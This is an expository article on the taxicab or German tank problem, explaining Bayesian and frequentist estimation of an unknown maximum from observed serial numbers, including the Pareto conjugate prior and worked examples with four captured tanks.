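# The taxicab problem: estimating an unknown maximum from the largest value seen

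## The problem and the assumptions behind it

In the taxicab problem, a city, a railway or an army has an unknown number of items with serial numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. An observer sees one or a few of them and tries to infer the total from their numbers. Statisticians also call this the tramcar problem, the locomotive problem and the German tank problem. In its general form, the problem is to estimate the upper end of a range from values that fall at random within it. The total must be at least the largest number seen. How much larger it is likely to be depends on how many numbers the observer has seen and, in some treatments, on what the observer believed about the total beforehand.

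The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have a well-known puzzle about blue and green cabs, which is a different problem, about base rates.

### Four versions of the puzzle

The tramcar example came from the mathematician M. H. A. Newman, who put the question to Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist and one of the founders of modern Bayesian statistics. In *Theory of Probability*, Jeffreys (1948) described a man who has to change trains in a foreign country, in a town he has never heard of and whose size he doesn't know. The first thing he sees is a tramcar numbered 100, and he wonders how many tramcars the town has. The passage is in section 4.8 of the second edition, though textbooks still quote it from the third edition of 1961. The problem seemed new to Jeffreys because the unknown is a whole number with no apparent upper limit. He therefore ruled out treating every total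 as equally probable in advance, and his answer depends on the prior he chose instead.

The taxi version of the problem had appeared in the literature by 1981, when the journal *Metrika* published Rao (1981), *Estimation Problems for Rectangular Distributions (Or the Taxi Problem Revisited)*. "Rectangular" is an older word for uniform and refers to the flat shape of the distribution's graph. In Minka (2001), *Bayesian inference of a uniform distribution*, a short note from the MIT Media Lab, an observer on a train passing a city sees a taxi numbered x and wants to know how many taxis the city has.

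The American statistician Frederick Mosteller posed the problem with locomotives, as problem 41 in *Fifty Challenging Problems in Probability with Solutions* (Dover, 1987). A railroad numbers its locomotives 1 to N, and one day you see number 60 and have to guess N. *The Locomotive Problem* (Zarebski, 2022) reproduces the second part, in which you have seen five locomotives, the largest number is again 60, and you have to guess N again. The estimate should be different after five sightings than after one, even though the largest number is the same, and much of the theory is about how different it should be.

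The tank version of the problem comes from real wartime work. During the Second World War, Allied analysts in London collected serial numbers from captured German equipment and records to estimate how much Germany was producing. Their estimates were far closer than those of conventional intelligence to the figures in records found after the war. Richard Ruggles and Henry Brodie published an account of the work, "An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II", in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in March 1947.

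All the worked examples use the same invented sample. An army has captured four enemy tanks, with serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60, and wants to know how many tanks the enemy has built.

The notation is also the same throughout. N is an unknown total that must be a whole number, and θ (theta) is an unknown maximum on a continuous scale. The number of observations is n and the largest of them is m, so the sample of tanks has n = 4 and m = 60. The symbols b and K are the parameters of the Pareto distribution, a curve that can express what someone believes about θ before seeing any data. The original works use other letters. Jeffreys wrote n for the unknown total, while Minka wrote a for the unknown maximum and N for the number of observations.

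### Three assumptions

The numbering must start at 1 and have no gaps. Jeffreys and Minka both stipulate consecutive numbers, because the highest number in existence is then also the number of items. If a railway scraps old locomotives and never reuses their numbers, the numbers on its remaining engines still carry information about the highest number it ever issued, but it owns fewer engines than that. A taxi office that starts its numbering at 1001 causes a larger error, since a visitor who sees taxi 1060 will estimate a fleet in the thousands when it may have fewer than a hundred cars. Downey (2020) explains in *Think Bayes* that wartime German tank serials came in blocks of 100 for each manufacturer and tank type, with some numbers in each block left unused, so the simple puzzle applied only within a block.

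The observer must also be equally likely to see each item, an assumption called uniform sampling. O'Reilly's *The tramcar problem*, a textbook section that reprints Jeffreys's puzzle, gives the number on the first tramcar a discrete uniform distribution, so each whole number from 1 to N has probability 1/N. Whether the assumption holds depends on the observer's position as well as the vehicles. If the town's newest trams all run on a line that does not pass the station, a traveller at the station will never see the highest numbers. Captured tanks may also be a biased sample, because tanks with low serial numbers are older and have had more time to reach the front and fall into enemy hands. An army that captures mostly old tanks will see a largest number that is too low for the size of the fleet.

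The doomsday argument, which Downey sets as an exercise, depends even more on the assumption of uniform sampling. About 108 billion people have been born so far. The argument treats a living person's place in that sequence as a serial number drawn at random from all the humans who will ever live, and uses it to estimate how many there will be. Nobody made such a draw, and whether a person may reason as if somebody had is a philosophical question that the arithmetic of the tank problem cannot settle.

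Finally, the observations must be independent, apart from one permitted complication. Independence means that, for a given N, one sighting has no bearing on which number comes next. The complication is sampling without replacement: an army cannot capture the same tank twice, so once number 19 is in its hands the next number comes from the N − 1 that remain. Every set of n different numbers is then as probable as every other set. The number of such sets is

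N(N − 1)(N − 2) … (N − n + 1) / n!

where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. With 80 tanks there are 1,581,580 possible sets of four, and 19, 40, 42 and 60 make up one of them. A traveller watching trams from a café is in a slightly different position, because the same tram can come past again. Each sighting then has N possible outcomes, however many came before.

Real observations often come in clusters. Tanks 40 and 42 may have left the factory in the same week, gone to the same unit and been lost in the same skirmish. The army would then have closer to three independent observations than four. If the four serial numbers were 57, 58, 59 and 60, an analyst should suspect, before calculating anything, that the tanks came from a single captured unit or that the numbering starts somewhere above 50.

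### Whole numbers and continuous scales

The mathematics is simpler when the unknown maximum, θ, is continuous rather than a count, and Minka treats the taxi numbers this way. An observation can be any value between 0 and θ, and the probability that it falls in a given interval within that range is the interval's length divided by θ. Some real quantities behave this way. If buses leave a stop every θ minutes and a passenger turns up at random moments, each wait is equally likely to be anything from 0 to θ minutes, so a week of waits is the same kind of sample as a handful of serial numbers.

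Trams and tanks are numbered in whole numbers, so the continuous scale is an approximation for them. It works well when the numbers are large, because a step of one unit then makes little difference. A traveller who sees tram 100 can treat the possible totals as points on a smooth curve with almost no loss of accuracy, but one who sees tram 3 has to treat totals of 3, 4 and 5 as separate possibilities. Jeffreys restricted his approximate solution to cases where the number seen is "fairly large".

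The continuous scale also requires the sample to be a small part of the whole, because it ignores the effect of sampling without replacement. With four tanks, raising the assumed total from 80 to 160 increases the number of possible sets of four from 1,581,580 to 26,294,360, so any particular set becomes less probable by a factor of 16.6. On the continuous scale, the probability density of n independent observations is 1/θⁿ, so doubling θ divides the density by 2⁴, or 16. The two factors differ by about 4 per cent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties in estimating a total from four tanks. If the army had captured 20 tanks, the continuous factor for the same change in total would be too low by a factor of almost four, and the analyst should use the whole-number formula.

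### Likelihood, prior and posterior

Suppose the enemy has 80 tanks. The probability of capturing the four tanks in the sample is then 1 in 1,581,580. With 160 tanks it is 1 in 26,294,360, and with 50 tanks it is zero, since no tank would carry the number 60. The likelihood is this probability treated as a function of N, with the sample held fixed. Its values are tiny because any particular set of four tanks is improbable, but only their ratios matter. The sample is 16.6 times as probable with 80 tanks as with 160. This ratio alone does not make a total of 80 more probable than a total of 160, because it doesn't account for how plausible each total was before the sample was seen.

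The likelihood depends on the sample only through its size, n, and its largest number, m. It is zero for every N below m, and for any other N the formula uses only n from the sample. The other three tanks could have had any other numbers below 60 without changing the likelihood. Mosteller could therefore leave out the four smaller numbers in the second part of his problem without making it harder.

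Downey divides the Bayesian treatment of the locomotive problem into two questions, which are how probable the data are for each possible N and what we knew about N before we saw the data. The likelihood answers the first, and the prior, a probability distribution over the possible totals, answers the second. An intelligence officer might base a prior on the floor space of the known factories or on the supply of steel. Newman's traveller has much less information, but he does know that few towns run a million trams.

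The posterior is the probability distribution for N given the data. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (Robert, Chopin and Rousseau, 2009), a reader's guide to Jeffreys's book, quotes his statement of the rule: posterior probabilities are proportional to the prior probabilities multiplied by the likelihoods. Suppose that the enemy must have either 80 tanks or 160, and that an officer at first thinks the two equally probable. After the four captures, the odds are 16.6 to 1 in favour of 80, a posterior probability of about 94 per cent. Suppose instead that a trusted informer had earlier persuaded the officer that 160 was ten times as probable as 80. The same four captures would then give 80 a probability of only about 62 per cent. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in the prior.

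### Estimators and upper bounds

People usually want a single number rather than a probability distribution. An estimator is a rule that turns any sample into such a number, and an estimate is the number it gives for a particular sample. A Bayesian can obtain an estimator by summarising the posterior, for instance by its mean or by its median, the value that N is equally likely to fall above or below. Frequentists treat N as fixed but unknown, so they assign it no probabilities. They judge an estimator by how it would perform over many samples from the same fleet.

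What counts as a good estimate depends on its purpose. *Inferences*, a teaching sheet built on Mosteller's puzzle, gives an example in which two locomotives are seen and the larger number is 60. It compares a guesser who wins a prize only for the exact total with one who wants to be close to the truth on average, and the two should follow different rules. Neither rule is wrong, so two estimates of the same fleet may differ only because they serve different purposes.

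A general deciding how many anti-tank guns to order may care less about the best single estimate of the enemy's total than about an upper bound, a figure that the total probably does not exceed. Bayesians and frequentists define such a bound differently. A 95 per cent credible bound is a value that N lies below with a posterior probability of 95 per cent, and computing it requires a prior. A 95 per cent confidence bound comes from a rule that requires no prior and gives a value at or above the true N in at least 95 per cent of repeated samples, whatever N is. The four captured tanks prove that the enemy has built at least 60, but no number of captures short of the whole fleet would prove a maximum. The general therefore also has to choose the percentage, according to how large a risk of being wrong is acceptable.

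## Why the upper bound lies above the largest value seen

The four captures are most probable if the fleet has exactly 60 tanks, which matches the largest number seen. But the likelihood also shows that 60 is a poor upper bound for the fleet size.

### The likelihood, one observation at a time

On the continuous scale, an observation has probability density 1/θ between 0 and θ, and zero outside that range. The likelihood is the same expression with the observation held fixed and θ allowed to vary. The number 19 contributes a factor of 1/θ if θ is at least 19, and a factor of zero if θ is smaller, because a range ending below 19 could not have produced it. The numbers 40, 42 and 60 contribute factors of the same kind, each with its own value as the cut-off.

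Since the observations are independent, the likelihood is the product of the four factors, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. For any θ below 60, the factor from the number 60 is zero. For any θ of 60 or more, all four factors equal 1/θ. With n observations, the likelihood is therefore

1/θⁿ if θ ≥ m, and 0 if θ < m.

Simon (2023), in *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem*, builds the whole-number likelihood in the same way, multiplying 1/N for the first capture by 1/(N − 1) for the second, and so on. The product is the probability of capturing the tanks in one particular order. Multiplying it by the number of possible orders gives the probability of capturing that set in any order. The number of orders is the same for every N, so it doesn't affect comparisons between totals.

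### Only the largest value and the count matter

The numbers 19, 40 and 42 affect the likelihood only through their count. Suppose you already know that the largest of the four numbers is 60. The other three are then a random set of three numbers from 1 to 59, and there are 32,509 such sets. The set 19, 40 and 42 has a probability of 1 in 32,509 whether the enemy has 60 tanks or 6,000, so learning it gives no evidence for one total over another. O'Neill (2022), in *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement*, proves the general result that the largest value is a sufficient statistic for N, which means that it contains all the information about N in a sample of a given size.

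The gaps between the numbers are no exception, because their average is m/n − 1, which depends only on m and n. Simon offers the intuition, for estimating the total, that if the captured numbers are widely spaced, the gap above the highest one is likely to be wide too. In the sample, the uncaptured numbers below 60 form gaps of 18, 20, 1 and 17, with an average of 14. If the lowest tank had been number 30 instead of 19, the first gap would have been 11 wider and the second 11 narrower, so the average would still have been 14.

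The lower numbers do help an analyst check the assumptions. As O'Neill points out, the analyst can use the entire sample to test whether the sampling was random, and a run such as 57, 58, 59 and 60 would cast doubt on that.

### An estimate that can miss in only one direction

The likelihood is zero below m and falls gradually above it, without ever reaching zero. If the assumptions hold, seeing tank 60 rules out a total of 55, whatever the prior, but larger totals remain possible. On the continuous scale, the likelihood at 75 is 41 per cent of its value at 60, falling to 20 per cent at 90, 6 per cent at 120 and about 1 per cent at 180. With ten observations and the same largest value seen, it falls much faster, to 11 per cent at 75 and 0.1 per cent at 120.

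The peak of this curve, m, is the maximum-likelihood estimate. Every other possible maximum is higher, so the estimate is either exactly right or too low. By contrast, in most measurement problems, such as averaging several weighings of a parcel, the estimate can be too high or too low. For tanks, m is exactly right only if the army captured the last one built, which has probability n/N, or 5 per cent with four captures from a fleet of 80. On the continuous scale the probability is zero, so the estimate is always too low.

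Minka calls the maximum-likelihood estimate "unsuitable for predicting future data" and compares the problem to estimating the variance of a bell curve, where the Bayesian estimate is also slightly larger than the maximum-likelihood one. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of θ that fits the data best. An upper bound must also allow for the values that fit almost as well, all of which are higher.

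### A symmetry argument without a prior

A simpler argument leads to the same conclusion without a prior. Suppose you have four values on a continuous scale, a fifth is about to arrive, and the five are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they might have come is equally probable. Ties have probability zero, so exactly one value is the largest, and it is equally likely to be any of the five. The fifth therefore exceeds the first four with probability 1/5. In general, after n observations, the next one sets a new record with probability 1/(n + 1), whereas assuming that θ equals m gives that event probability zero.

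The argument does not need uniform sampling. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, state it for independent values from any one distribution: the next value falls into each of the n + 1 intervals between the sorted observations, including the open one above the maximum, with an expected probability of 1/(n + 1). Under uniform sampling, the next value exceeds m with probability (θ − m)/θ, the share of the range that lies above m, so this share must average one fifth over repeated samples of four. It varies a good deal from sample to sample, exceeding one half in one sample in 16 and falling below one twentieth in about one in five.

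The result is exact for captured tanks, provided there is a fifth tank to capture, because no number can come up twice. It is slightly too high for trams that may pass again, because the next tram's number may equal the record without beating it. In a town with only one tram, for example, a new record is impossible.

A bound on the next observation is weaker than a bound on θ. After 19 observations, the next one will be below m with probability 19/20, so m is a 95 per cent upper bound for the twentieth value. But m is not an upper bound for θ, because on the continuous scale θ lies above m however many observations there are.

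Statisticians have disagreed about what the figure of 1/(n + 1) means after the data are observed. Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?*, trace the dispute to Jeffreys, who proposed that after two observations the third is equally likely to fall below both, between them or above both, with a probability of 1/3 for each. The statistician R. A. Fisher objected that such figures describe frequencies over hypothetical repetitions and are not coherent degrees of belief. Bruce Hill later extended the rule to any number of observations, and *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (2026) applies it to quantities that cannot be negative, such as lifetimes.

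The tank sample supports Fisher's point. Hill's rule gives the next number a 1/5 probability of falling between 40 and 42. Under uniform sampling, the probability is at most 1/30, because the interval is two units wide and the range is at least 60 units long. Before the captures, 1/5 was the correct probability for the interval between the second and third values, whatever they turned out to be. Once an analyst can see how narrow that interval is, 1/5 is no longer sensible. Datta and colleagues prove that no ordinary probability model for an infinite exchangeable sequence can give all the intervals equal probability after every sample.

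The width of the interval above m is unknown. With the scale-invariant prior, proportional to 1/θ, Minka's formula gives a probability of exactly 1/(n + 1) that the next observation exceeds m, whatever the sampled values. An observer who knows more about θ should use a different probability.

### How the gap shrinks

The same prior gives a simple formula for the upper bound. The 95 per cent credible bound is

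m × 20^(1/n)

where 20 is 1 divided by the 5 per cent risk of being wrong. For a 99 per cent bound, 100 takes the place of 20.

| Observations (n) | 95% bound, as a multiple of m | 99% bound, as a multiple of m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 10 |
| 4 | 2.11 | 3.16 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.58 |
| 20 | 1.16 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 1.05 |

For the four tanks, the 95 per cent bound is about 127, more than twice the largest number seen. After a single sighting, the bound is 20 times m, which is too loose to be of much use, but it falls sharply with the next few observations.

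When n is large, the gap between m and the 95 per cent bound is close to 3m/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Doubling the number of observations then halves the gap. Halving the error in an average typically takes four times as many observations, because that error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Many problems in which the unknown is the edge of a distribution share the faster rate. *Semiparametric posterior limits* (2013) proves, for a broad class of them, that the posterior for the edge approaches an exponential curve whose width is proportional to 1/n. The prior has to allow for values around the true one, but its exact shape stops mattering as the observations accumulate.

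The statistician Leo Goodman tried the method on office furniture at the University of Chicago, where desks and bookcases carried serial numbers. Höhle and Held (2006) reanalyse his data in *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population*. The largest number among 31 randomly chosen items was 2,787, and the formula above puts the 95 per cent bound at about 3,070. Höhle and Held, who use whole numbers and a prior that treats all totals as equally probable, get 3,078. Records found later showed 2,885 items, so the largest number seen was 98 below the true total and both bounds were above it.

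In Simon's simulated fleet of 20 tanks, the gap between the upper bound and the largest number seen narrows as more tanks are captured. After three captures, numbered 3, 14 and 15, the smallest set of totals with at least 80 per cent of the posterior probability runs from 15 to 25. After nine more captures, the set contains only 19 and 20.

### When the bound can equal the largest value

The maximum cannot be smaller than m, the largest value seen, so an upper credible bound lies above m exactly when the posterior probability that the maximum equals m is less than the bound's level. For example, a 95 per cent bound lies above m unless the observer is at least 95 per cent sure that m is the maximum.

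On the continuous scale, a smooth prior gives no probability to any single point. As long as it extends above m, every credible bound is therefore higher than m, even a 1 per cent bound. With whole numbers, the total can equal m with positive probability. Höhle and Held show that this probability is (n − 1)/m when the prior treats all totals as equally probable and there are at least two observations. For the four tanks it is 3/60, or 5 per cent. The 5 per cent quantile of the posterior, the lowest total with at least 5 per cent of the probability at or below it, is therefore 60.

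For the 95 per cent bound to equal m, the army would need to have captured almost the whole fleet. If it held 58 tanks and the highest number was 60, the probability that N = 60 would be 57/60, or exactly 95 per cent, and the bound would be 60. Simon notes that even a complete run of numbers leaves N uncertain, because the highest-numbered tank may not have been captured. If the army held every tank from 1 to 60, it could be 98.3 per cent sure that there were no more, and a 99 per cent bound would be 61.

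The most probable value can also equal m, even when an upper bound is far above it. Minka's posterior peaks at m, and so does the whole-number posterior of Höhle and Held. Under the flat prior, a guesser who wins a prize only for the exact number of tanks should answer 60, although the odds are 19 to 1 that the enemy has more. Other priors can move the peak, so an officer with good reason to expect about 100 tanks might find the most probable total well above 60.

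Finally, the prior may rule out every total above m. Suppose a city's law allows at most 60 taxis, numbered from 1, and a visitor who knows this sees taxi 60. The sighting rules out every smaller total and the law rules out every larger one, so the visitor can be certain there are 60. If the next taxi is number 61, no total has both a positive prior probability and a positive likelihood, so Bayes' rule gives no answer. The visitor then has to give up either the belief that the city enforces its limit or the assumption that the numbering has no gaps.

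## The Pareto prior and how it is updated

In the continuous version of the problem, the likelihood is 1/θⁿ for any θ of at least m. A Pareto prior is also proportional to a power of θ above some minimum, so multiplying the two gives another power of θ, and an analyst can work out the posterior by hand. Minka uses this prior for the taxicab problem, and the 95 per cent bound of m × 20^(1/n) is a special case of his result.

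### What b and K express

The Pareto prior has the density

K·b^K / θ^(K+1) if θ ≥ b, and 0 if θ < b

where b and K are positive numbers. The parameter b is the smallest maximum that the observer considers possible. An officer with an aerial photograph of 50 enemy tanks might set b to 50, because the enemy has at least that many.

The shape parameter K determines how quickly the density falls above b. The prior probability that θ exceeds any t above b is (b/t)^K. The probability that θ is more than twice b is therefore 1/2^K, which is 50 per cent for K = 1, 25 per cent for K = 2 and about 3 per cent for K = 5. To choose K when b is 50, the officer can estimate the probability that the enemy has more than 100 tanks. If the estimate is 25 per cent, K is 2.

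The density is highest at b and falls steadily from there, which limits the beliefs that a Pareto prior can express. An officer who thinks the enemy probably has about 100 tanks, but may have 60 or 150, needs a prior with a peak in the middle, which usually takes a computer to update.

### Multiplying the prior by the likelihood

For any θ of at least b, the prior density is

K·b^K / θ^(K+1).

Multiplying this by the likelihood, 1/θⁿ, gives

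K·b^K / θ^(n+K+1).

The product is zero below b, where the prior is zero, and below m, where the likelihood is zero. It is positive only from c = max(m, b) upwards.

A posterior must have a total probability of 1, so the next step is to find the area under the product from c to infinity. Integration gives

K·b^K / ((n+K)·c^(n+K)).

Dividing the product by this area cancels K·b^K and leaves the posterior density:

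(n+K)·c^(n+K) / θ^(n+K+1) if θ ≥ c, and 0 if θ < c.

This is another Pareto distribution, with c in place of b and K + n in place of K. Because the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, the Pareto distribution is a conjugate prior for the uniform likelihood. Each new observation adds 1 to the shape and, if it is larger than the current minimum, becomes the new minimum.

Because each observation adds 1 to the shape, K acts like a number of earlier observations. Suppose an observer starts with the scale-invariant prior, 1/θ, and sees two tanks, the higher numbered 50. The posterior is a Pareto distribution with minimum 50 and shape 2, which is the same as the prior of the officer with the photograph. That prior therefore carries as much weight as two captured tanks. Asai (2023), in *Analytical Conjugate Priors for Subclasses of Generalized Pareto Distributions*, calls K a pseudocount.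 K need not be a whole number, so a very unsure officer could set it to a half.

Most textbook conjugate priors belong to likelihoods in the exponential family, a large class of distributions that includes the bell curve. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) presents the uniform and Pareto pair as an example of conjugacy outside that class. *Dr. Neurosymbolic* (Asai, 2022), a memo that uses the taxicab example to explain the pair to AI researchers, cites a theorem that helps explain why such examples are rare. If the range of possible data is fixed, only the exponential family allows an analyst to condense a sample of any size into a fixed number of figures without losing information about the unknown. The theorem does not apply to the uniform distribution because its range ends at θ, which is unknown. Two figures, m and n, are enough to summarize any sample, and a prior with two parameters can be updated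 with them.

### Estimates and bounds from the posterior

The posterior probability that θ exceeds a value t, where t is above c, is (c/t)^(K+n). Setting this probability to one half and solving for t gives the posterior median:

2^(1/(K+n)) × c.

Setting it to α, the accepted risk of being wrong, gives the credible bound at level 1 − α:

c × α^(−1/(K+n)).

For a 95 per cent bound, α is 0.05 and the formula becomes c × 20^(1/(K+n)). The mode, where the density is highest, is c itself. The mean is the integral of θ times the posterior density, which works out as

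(K+n)·c / (K+n−1)

provided that K + n is greater than 1. Otherwise the mean is infinite, because the density falls too slowly for the integral to converge.

Each of the three point estimates suits a different loss function. The median minimises the expected absolute error, the distance between the estimate and θ. The mean minimises the expected squared error, which penalises large errors more heavily. The mode suits a loss that is the same for all errors except tiny ones, which incur no loss.

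The usual reason for choosing the posterior mean is that it minimizes expected squared error, but this applies only if that error is finite, which requires K + n to be greater than 2. With K set to zero and two observations, the mean is 2m, but the expected squared error is infinite for every estimate. The posterior median doesn't need this condition. With K at zero, it is finite even after one observation, when it equals 2m.

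For an observer with no information beyond the data, Minka lets K and b shrink towards zero, so that the prior approaches the scale-invariant prior, which is proportional to 1/θ. This prior is improper because the area under 1/θ is infinite, but a single observation gives a posterior with a total probability of 1. The four captured tanks, taken in ascending order, change the posterior as follows.

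| Tank captured | Minimum, c | Shape | Median | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 1 | 38.0 | 380 |
| 40 | 40 | 2 | 56.6 | 179 |
| 42 | 42 | 3 | 52.9 | 114 |
| 60 | 60 | 4 | 71.4 | 127 |

The final row would be the same if the army had captured the tanks in any other order. The third capture raises the maximum from 40 to 42, but the median falls from 56.6 to 52.9 because the increase is small and a third low number is further evidence against a large fleet. The fourth capture raises the maximum by 18, enough to raise both the median and the bound.

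After all four captures the posterior mean is 4 × 60/3, or 80. It is higher than the median because the posterior has a long upper tail. The probability that θ exceeds 80 is only 32 per cent. With more data the three estimates move closer together. For an example in Asai's 2023 paper, with 100 captured tanks and a largest number of 993, the same formulas give a median of about 1,000, a mean of 1,003 and a 95 per cent bound of 1,023.

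### Adding information from elsewhere

The officer with the photograph starts with b = 50 and K = 2. This prior has a median of 70.7, a mean of 100 and a 95 per cent bound of 224. The four captures raise the minimum to 60 and the shape to 6. A second officer has a factory document showing that the enemy has built at least 90 tanks, and sets b = 90 and K = 2. This prior has a median of 127 and a 95 per cent bound of 402.

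| Prior | Minimum, c | Shape | Median | Mean | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b and K near 0 | 60 | 4 | 71.4 | 80 | 127 |
| b = 50, K = 2 | 60 | 6 | 67.3 | 72 | 99 |
| b = 90, K = 2 | 90 | 6 | 101.0 | 108 | 148 |

The photograph does not change the minimum, because tank 60 already shows that the fleet is larger than 50. It lowers the estimates only because its K of 2 counts as two extra observations. With 100 captures and a largest number of 993, the same K would lower the 95 per cent bound by less than one tank.

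For the second officer, the minimum stays at 90. The largest captured number, 60, does not affect the posterior, which would be the same if that number were 12 or 89. Capturing four numbers below 90 still makes smaller fleets more probable and lowers the median from 127 to 101.

If a prior sets b too high, more data can't correct the error. Suppose the document is a forgery and the enemy has only 60 tanks. Further captures will bring the second officer's bound down towards 90, but never below it. The officer should still notice the problem from the captured numbers, because if there were at least 90 tanks, the probability that 30 independent captures would all have numbers of 60 or less is at most (60/90)^30, or about 5 in a million.

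### Predicting the next number

A traveller may want to know which cab will come next, and an army which tank it will capture next. If θ were known, the next value, x, would have a density of 1/θ from 0 to θ. Since θ is unknown, Minka averages this density over the posterior. The average includes only values of θ that are at least c, as the posterior requires, and at least x, since a smaller maximum could not produce x. The result is the predictive density:

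(n+K) / ((n+K+1)·c) if x ≤ c

(n+K)·c^(n+K) / ((n+K+1)·x^(n+K+1)) if x > c.

The density is flat up to c and then falls as a power of x. The flat part has probability (n+K)/(n+K+1), so values above c have probability 1/(n+K+1). As K approaches zero, this approaches 1/(n+1), the probability of a new record from the symmetry argument. A larger K lowers this probability, as extra observations would.

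In the four-tank example, if K and b are near zero, the probability that the next number exceeds 60 is 20 per cent, that it exceeds 75 is 8 per cent, and that it exceeds 120 is 1 per cent.

Minka advises anyone predicting the next cab to use this predictive density instead of estimating θ. Treating a point estimate as the true maximum gives wrong probabilities. With the posterior median of 71.4, the probability of a number above 60 is 16 per cent, which is too low, and numbers above 71.4 have probability zero, although the predictive density gives them 10 per cent. With the posterior mean of 80, the probability of a number above 60 is 25 per cent, which is too high, and numbers above 80 have probability zero instead of 6 per cent. An estimate of 75 gives the correct 20 per cent for a number above 60, but it still rules out numbers above 75. No single value of θ can reproduce the predictive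 density, because a uniform distribution has a sharp upper edge and the observer does not know where that edge is.

Asai's 2023 paper derives a different predictive distribution, which is flat and ends at (n+K+1)·c/(n+K), or 75 for the tanks. It integrates over every θ from c upwards, even when x is larger than c, so it includes maxima too small to have produced x. This distribution has the correct total probability above c, but it wrongly excludes the long tail.

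The predictive density applies to one observation at a time. If the army expects to capture four more tanks, the probability that all four will have numbers below 60 is 50 per cent. Raising 80 per cent to the fourth power gives only 41 per cent, because it ignores that each low number suggests that θ is small and so makes the next low number more probable. In general, the probability that none of the next k values exceeds c is (n+K)/(n+K+k).

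After a single sighting, with K and b near zero, x and m²/x have the same predictive distribution, a property Minka calls curious. If a traveller has seen tram 100, the next tram has a 25 per cent chance of having a number below 50 and the same chance of having one above 200. Likewise, a number below 10 is as likely as one above 1,000.

### Comparing models with the evidence

The area found in the derivation, which then cancelled out of the posterior's shape, has a use of its own. It is the evidence, the probability density of the observed values averaged over the prior:

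K / ((n+K)·b^n) if m ≤ b

K·b^K / ((n+K)·m^(n+K)) if m > b.

The ratio of the evidence under two models measures how strongly the data favour one over the other. For the four tanks, the evidence is about 3.5 times as high under the prior with b = 50 as under the prior with b = 90. Anyone who trusted the photograph and the document equally beforehand should now favour the photograph by about 3.5 to 1. The evidence is lower under the second prior because it excludes fleets of 60 to 90 tanks, the sizes that make the captures most probable.

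Minka describes the evidence as the probability that all the observations came from the same uniform distribution, which suggests using it to test whether two samples share a distribution. Suppose the army has also captured four trucks, the highest of them number 15, and wants to know whether trucks and tanks share one series of serial numbers. Let the prior for any series have b = 10 and K = 1. If the series are separate, the total evidence is the evidence for the tanks multiplied by the evidence for the trucks. If they are shared, it is the evidence for eight vehicles with a largest number of 60. The data favour separate series by about 61 to 1. If the highest truck had been number 55, they would have favoured a shared series by about 11 to 1.

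Such comparisons require a proper prior. As K approaches zero, so does the evidence, whatever the data, so an analyst cannot use the scale-invariant prior to decide between one series and two. That prior still works for estimating θ, because the vanishing factor cancels out of the posterior.

### Earlier work on the pair

Asai's 2022 memo cites several earlier works that use this pair for Bayesian estimates of an unknown minimum or maximum. In the oldest, *Sequential Minimax Estimation* (1952), Kiefer studied how many observations to buy when each has a fixed price. The loss was the squared fractional error, ((θ − estimate)/θ)², plus the cost of the observations. He looked for the minimax rule, which has the smallest worst-case expected loss over all values of θ. He measured the error as a fraction of θ because the worst case for ordinary squared or absolute error is infinite under every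 rule.

Kiefer began with a prior proportional to 1/θ between a small positive number and 1, and zero elsewhere. The posterior is a Pareto distribution cut off at 1, although he did not call it that in his calculations. He then let the lower limit shrink to zero and proved that the best plan is to fix the number of observations in advance and estimate θ as

(n+2)·m / (n+1).

For the tanks this is 72, slightly above the posterior median. The expected squared fractional error is 1/(n+1)² whatever θ is, so an analyst can find the best n by minimizing the sum of this error and the cost of the observations. If each observation costs as much as a squared fractional error of 0.02, the best n is four, because a fifth observation would reduce the expected error by only about 0.012.

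Morris DeGroot's textbook *Optimal Statistical Decisions* (1970) has a section on the Pareto distribution and another on a version with two unknown ends. Rossman, Short and Parks (1998) wrote *Bayes Estimators for the Continuous Uniform Distribution* for students who had learned several classical estimators of θ but had no clear way to choose between them. They derived those estimators as Bayesian ones from a family of improper priors, so that students could compare them by their priors and loss functions. In an example from Minka, with K = 1 and b near zero, the posterior mean is (n+1)m/n, the same as the unbiased estimator.

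### When both ends are unknown

A taxi office that starts its numbering at 1001 breaks the assumption that the range begins at zero. An analyst who suspects this can treat the lower end of the range, λ (lambda), as a second unknown. The likelihood is then 1/(θ − λ)ⁿ, provided that λ is no higher than the smallest observation and θ no lower than the largest. The conjugate prior is DeGroot's two-ended version, the bilateral bivariate Pareto distribution, with density

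K(K+1)·(b − a)^K / (θ − λ)^(K+2) if λ ≤ a and θ ≥ b

where a is the highest value that the observer considers possible for the lower end. The update follows the same pattern as before. *conjugate_bivariate_uniformHelpers.R*, part of the pcvr package for the statistics language R, replaces a with the smallest observation if that is lower, replaces b with the largest if that is higher, and adds n to the shape.

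The lowest tank, number 19, now matters as well as the highest. If the observer starts with a prior proportional to 1/(θ − λ), which has no preferred location or scale, the distance from 19 up to θ has a Pareto posterior with shape n − 1 = 3 and a minimum of 41, the observed range. The median for θ is 70.7 and the 95 per cent bound is 130, close to the 71.4 and 127 for a range that starts at zero. The next number has a one in five chance of exceeding 60 and the same chance of falling below 19, which agrees with the symmetry argument.

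The choice of method matters much more for the taxi office. If a visitor sees taxis 1019, 1040, 1042 and 1060, the formula for a range starting at zero gives a median for θ of about 1,261. The formula for two unknown ends gives a median of 1,070.7 and a mean width of 82 for the range. The second formula requires at least two different taxi numbers, since a single number contains no information about the width.

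Murray (2009), in *Notes on unknown uniform distributions in hierarchical probabilistic models*, uses a different prior, which makes all pairs of endpoints within some broad outer limits equally probable. As the limits recede to infinity, the evidence becomes proportional to 1/(observed range)^(n − 2). Murray interprets this as giving equal weight to all smallest and largest values, with the other n − 2 values distributed uniformly between them. For moderate amounts of data, the posterior is close to that from any broad proper prior. However, the constant in front of the evidence shrinks to zero, so the limiting form is no use for comparing models.

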